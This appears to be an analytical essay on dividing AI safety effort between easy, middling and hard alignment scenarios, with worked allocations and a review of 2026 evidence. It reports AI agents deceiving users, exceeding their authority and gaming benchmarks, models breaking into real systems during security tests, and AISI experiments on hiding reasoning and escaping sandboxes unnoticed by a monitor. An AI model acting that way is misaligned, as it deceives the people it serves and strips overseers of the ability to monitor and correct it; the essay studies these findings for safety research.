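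Returns are logarithmic if every doubling of effort achieves the same amount. The expected benefit in a world that gets a share *x* of the effort is then that world's product multiplied by ln *x*, plus a constant. Extra effort there adds benefit at a rate of the product divided by *x*. The best division makes this rate equal in all three worlds, because otherwise moving some effort to a world with a higher rate would help. Each world's share is therefore proportional to its product. The products add up to 5.2, so the shares are 0.3 / 5.2 = 6%, 4.0 / 5.2 = 77% and 0.9 / 5.2 = 17%.

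Supporters of a halt would dispute the 3 for the hard world. If a halt were feasible enough to raise that figure to 10, the shares would be 4%, 55% and 41%.

Logarithmic returns are realistic for a research field where people pursue the best ideas first. But assuming them gives every world some effort, whatever the figures are, because the formula treats the first efforts as enormously valuable. A treaty campaign might instead achieve nothing until it is large, like the vaccine programme with too small a budget. In that case, a token 17% could be wasted, and people should either run a serious campaign or not start one.

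### Crowding and skill

The shares describe the whole field, so a person choosing what to work on should consider where everyone else is already working. Most alignment research and much AI policy work already assumes that the problem is tractable. Suppose 100 people work in the field, with 10 on the easy world, 85 on the middle and 5 on the hard. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds about 4.0 / 85 = 0.047 in the middle world and 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 in the hard one. The newcomer should therefore work on the hard world, even though the middle one deserves most of the field's effort. This remains true until about 14 people have joined the hard world, when another person would add about as much in either.

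Working on the hard world is 3.8 times as good a choice for someone equally suited to research and campaigning, but a researcher's skills can outweigh this. If she would get five times as much done as a researcher because she is a gifted experimenter and a poor campaigner, she should stay in research. Many alignment researchers are probably in this position, so the field may have to recruit people for the neglected work from other fields, such as diplomacy or arms control.

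### The value of finding out

Suppose the field could learn for certain which world is real before spending its effort. With constant returns, 100 units spent on the middle world without this knowledge have an expected value of 400. With it, the field could spend all 100 on whichever world was real, for an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 300 = 520. It would be worth spending up to 23% of the effort on finding out, since the remaining 77% would still have an expected value of 400.

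Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives an alarm in 80% of hard worlds and a false alarm in 10% of the others. After an alarm, the hard world is 77% likely and the field should switch to it. Using the test raises the expected value from 400 to 432, so it is worth spending at most about 7% of the effort on it. A test that caught 60% of hard worlds and gave false alarms in 20% of the others would be worth nothing. Even after an alarm, the middle world would be the better choice, because work there is so much more effective.

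Tests for dangerous AI may not be very good yet. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Better tests would therefore be valuable if they arrived in time and somebody was prepared to act on the results.

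### Measures that help in one world and harm in another

So far we have assumed that effort aimed at the wrong world is merely wasted, but it could also do damage. A careful company at the frontier might improve the outcome in the middle world by finding methods that its rivals copy. In the hard world, it would mostly bring the catastrophe forward and leave less time to negotiate a halt. Suppose such a company adds 4 percentage points to the chance of survival in the middle world and subtracts 3 in the hard one. If the middle world has a probability of 0.4 and the hard world 0.3, the average gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.7 points.

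Compare it with a plan to give outside evaluators better access to AI models and publish what they find. In the middle world this could expose flaws while companies can still fix them, and in the hard world it could supply the evidence for a halt. If it adds 1.5 points in the middle world and 1 in the hard one, the average is 0.9. A person who thought only about the middle world would choose the frontier company, by 4 points to 1.5, and would be wrong. (If the middle world stays at 40%, the company is the better choice only when the hard world is less than 25% likely.)

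A halt can also do harm in other worlds. If only the most careful countries kept to it, less careful ones might take the lead, which could cause a catastrophe in a middling world where humanity would otherwise have avoided one. This objection applies to a partial or badly enforced halt. Designing ways to verify an agreement would reduce the danger, and that work can begin before anyone halts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

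Evidence helps us judge whether alignment is easy, middling or hard only if it is more likely in one of those cases than in another. Much of the reassuring evidence from 2026 doesn't help, because weak AI systems would be fairly safe in all three.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a chain of claims about the models the company was then using, including that they were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely to affect all their behaviour. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than on their training or the company's safeguards, and called the report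 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This is some evidence about the risk in July 2026, but very little about how hard alignment is. If a model is safe because it is weak, a stronger one may not be safe. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to check the company, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. These ties give more reason to distrust the review's agreement that risk was low than its criticisms, which a friendly reviewer would have been tempted to leave out.

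The trend is less comforting. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic's rating had risen to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged the risk from automated research low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a rise would happen in any world where AI was becoming more capable, so it too is better evidence about timing than about difficulty.

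How models misbehave is more informative. In a June report, METR (2026) found that AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial tests. The following month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

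These findings count against the view that intelligence leads to good behaviour, since the models were far more capable than their predecessors and still behaved badly. They don't show that alignment is intractable, because a company may be able to train away such faults once it finds them. Suppose we judge findings like these to be 1.5 times as likely in the middle world as in the easy one, and twice as likely in the hard one. The probabilities of the easy, middle and hard worlds then move from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With logarithmic returns, the hard world's share of effort rises only from 17% to 22%.

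### The AI Security Institute on monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This works less well if the monitored model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, or can choose what to leave out.

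The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at obeying an instruction to leave something out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

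In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

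The experiments measured what models can do when told to. They don't show that models want to escape, or how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence that alignment is hard. They are much better evidence that its difficulty will become harder to assess. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that in 96% of cases in one alignment test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, we can't conclude much about how it behaves at other times.

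Monitoring is one of the main tools for making a middling alignment problem manageable, so if it fails, more of the cases we now consider middling will look hard. But it hasn't failed yet, and AISI still considers it useful, so research that preserves or replaces it may be more valuable now than in a few years.

### Pinker's case against doom

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the high estimates of risk. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, begins with *AI 2027*, the scenario by Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a superintelligent system pretends to be aligned and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker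 Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

Pinker has made the underlying argument since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. People associate intelligence with a desire for power because evolution gave humans both, but engineers don't have to give a machine that desire. Engineers also test their products, and it would be strange for them to build a system that could take over the world but couldn't understand what they meant.

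This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone leads to conquest. It also shows that a detailed story about how AI could kill everyone isn't evidence that it probably will. But if intelligence and goals are separate, a very intelligent system can have bad goals as easily as good ones, which undermines the view that alignment is guaranteed. Developers also train a model and then try to discover what it has learned, rather than designing its goals directly. A system could understand what its makers meant without caring about it. The agents in METR's June report, for example, probably knew that their users didn't want them to cheat.

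Pinker's remark about moods also applies to low estimates. If nobody can justify 25%, nobody can justify 0.1% by the same standard. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey shows that worry about the risk isn't limited to Alexander's circle or to people selling AI, but it doesn't show that 10% is right, since the researchers have never observed such an event either.

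In an earlier letter, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepts that the dangers of AI are real but objects that "doomerism may be counterproductive". According to Robbins, both Pinker and Alexander want regulation and neither wants a ban. Pinker therefore seems closer to thinking that ordinary care will be enough than to thinking that alignment is guaranteed.

Suppose a reader finds Pinker persuasive and changes the probabilities to 0.6 for the easy world, 0.3 for the middle and 0.1 for the hard. With the same effectiveness and logarithmic returns, the shares become 15%, 77% and 8%. The middle world's share stays the same, and the hard world's falls by about half. The sum of the products drops from 5.2 to 3.9, so an extra unit of effort on AI safety is worth a quarter less. The essay therefore gives this reader more reason to consider working on a different problem than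 to switch to a different kind of alignment work.
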